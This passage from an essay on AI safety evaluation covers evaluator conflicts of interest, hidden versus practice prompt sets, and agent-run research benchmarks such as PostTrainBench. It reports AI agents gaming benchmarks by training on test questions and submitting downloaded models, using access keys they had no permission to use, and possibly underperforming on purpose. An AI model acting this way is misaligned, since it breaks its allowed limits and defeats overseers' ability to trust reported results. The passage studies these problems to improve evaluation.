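Rules on conflicts of interest are a partial substitute. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises one such set of rules, written by the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company under test and offers the evaluator a well-paid job there during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that the rules don't cover pending job offers and can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models after a harsh report.

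### Practice items and hidden items

A test can combine public practice items with hidden official ones. Developers then know what kind of request to expect, and outsiders can judge whether the examples are reasonable. Scale AI, which produced FORTRESS, uses both public and private prompts on its leaderboard to guard against contamination.

This design also lets the organiser detect tuning. Because AILuminate's two sets come from the same pool, a model that was trained on neither should have about the same unsafe rate on both. At an unsafe rate of 2%, with 12,000 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.35 percentage points. If tuning on the practice prompts cut a model's unsafe rate on them to 1% while its official rate stayed at 2%, the gap would be obvious.

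Comparing a model's scores on the practice and official prompts can understate the effect of tuning on the practice set. MLCommons allowed its suppliers to write some prompts as variants of others, so a practice prompt may closely resemble one in the official set. Tuning on the practice prompt could also improve the response to the official one, which would narrow the gap between the two scores.

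Hidden prompts may not stay hidden either. To test a commercial model, the organiser has to send the prompts to the developer's computers, and a developer who kept them could use them in later training. MLCommons therefore holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. Vidgen and colleagues had also considered publishing prompts after a delay of, for example, six months. If organisers released each set after retiring it, outsiders could check old results and researchers could use the prompts as a baseline, while the current test stayed secret. A retired set may be nearly as useful as a current one for testing a new defence, provided that the underlying model predates the set's release.

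### AI agents that raise safety scores

Preparing for a test becomes a more serious problem when an AI agent does the research. In November 2026 frmsaul proposed a large benchmark of safety research tasks, provisionally called AISafetyResearchBench. Each task would produce a number that anyone can check, such as resistance to jailbreaks or success in finding a model's hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* and a few other benchmarks already cover parts of this.

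Frmsaul argues that even an untrusted agent could do such work, since people can check the score. Human researchers would still decide what to measure and would have more time for problems that can't be scored, such as whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. A leaderboard might also lead AI companies to compete on safety research, as they already do on capabilities. Some results could also make models more capable, but frmsaul expects this effect to be small compared with that of the money and talent already going into capabilities.

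*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for capability research. It gave agents a small language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and ten hours on one powerful chip to raise the model's score on a public benchmark. The test used four small models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as maths and coding.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The agents did better on narrow tasks, and one got a Google model to 89% on a test of software tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the original models averaged 18.1% with only a few worked examples added to their prompts, so much of the overall gain may come from learning the format of the test.

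Some agents cheated on PostTrainBench by training on the test questions, submitting a ready-made model from the web instead of training their own, or generating training data with access keys they had found but had no permission to use. Rank and colleagues use a language model to look for the first two kinds of cheating, and give any run it flags the untrained model's score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) suggests that several of PostTrainBench's rules may have been added in response to cheating in earlier trials. Models cheat on other tests too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that all five leading models it had evaluated cheated.

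Not every agent trained on the test questions. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to remove them from the training data, and still raised the coding score of the model it was training from zero to 37.3%.

These cases weaken the argument that people can trust a result because they can check the score. A ready-made model from the web does get a high score, so checking the score would reveal nothing wrong. Someone also has to check how the agent got it. In safety research, an agent told to reduce jailbreaks might train the model on the test prompts or make it refuse everything. Testing the model on hidden prompts would expose the first trick, and testing it on harmless requests would expose the second, but an agent may find others that nobody has anticipated. Researchers would probably need to read the code behind the best scores, which would use up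 some of the time they had hoped to save.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because it leaves no suspiciously good result to investigate. Frmsaul hopes the benchmark would help reveal it. A low score could also mean the agent is bad at the task, so researchers would have to compare the score with the agent's results on capability research of similar difficulty.
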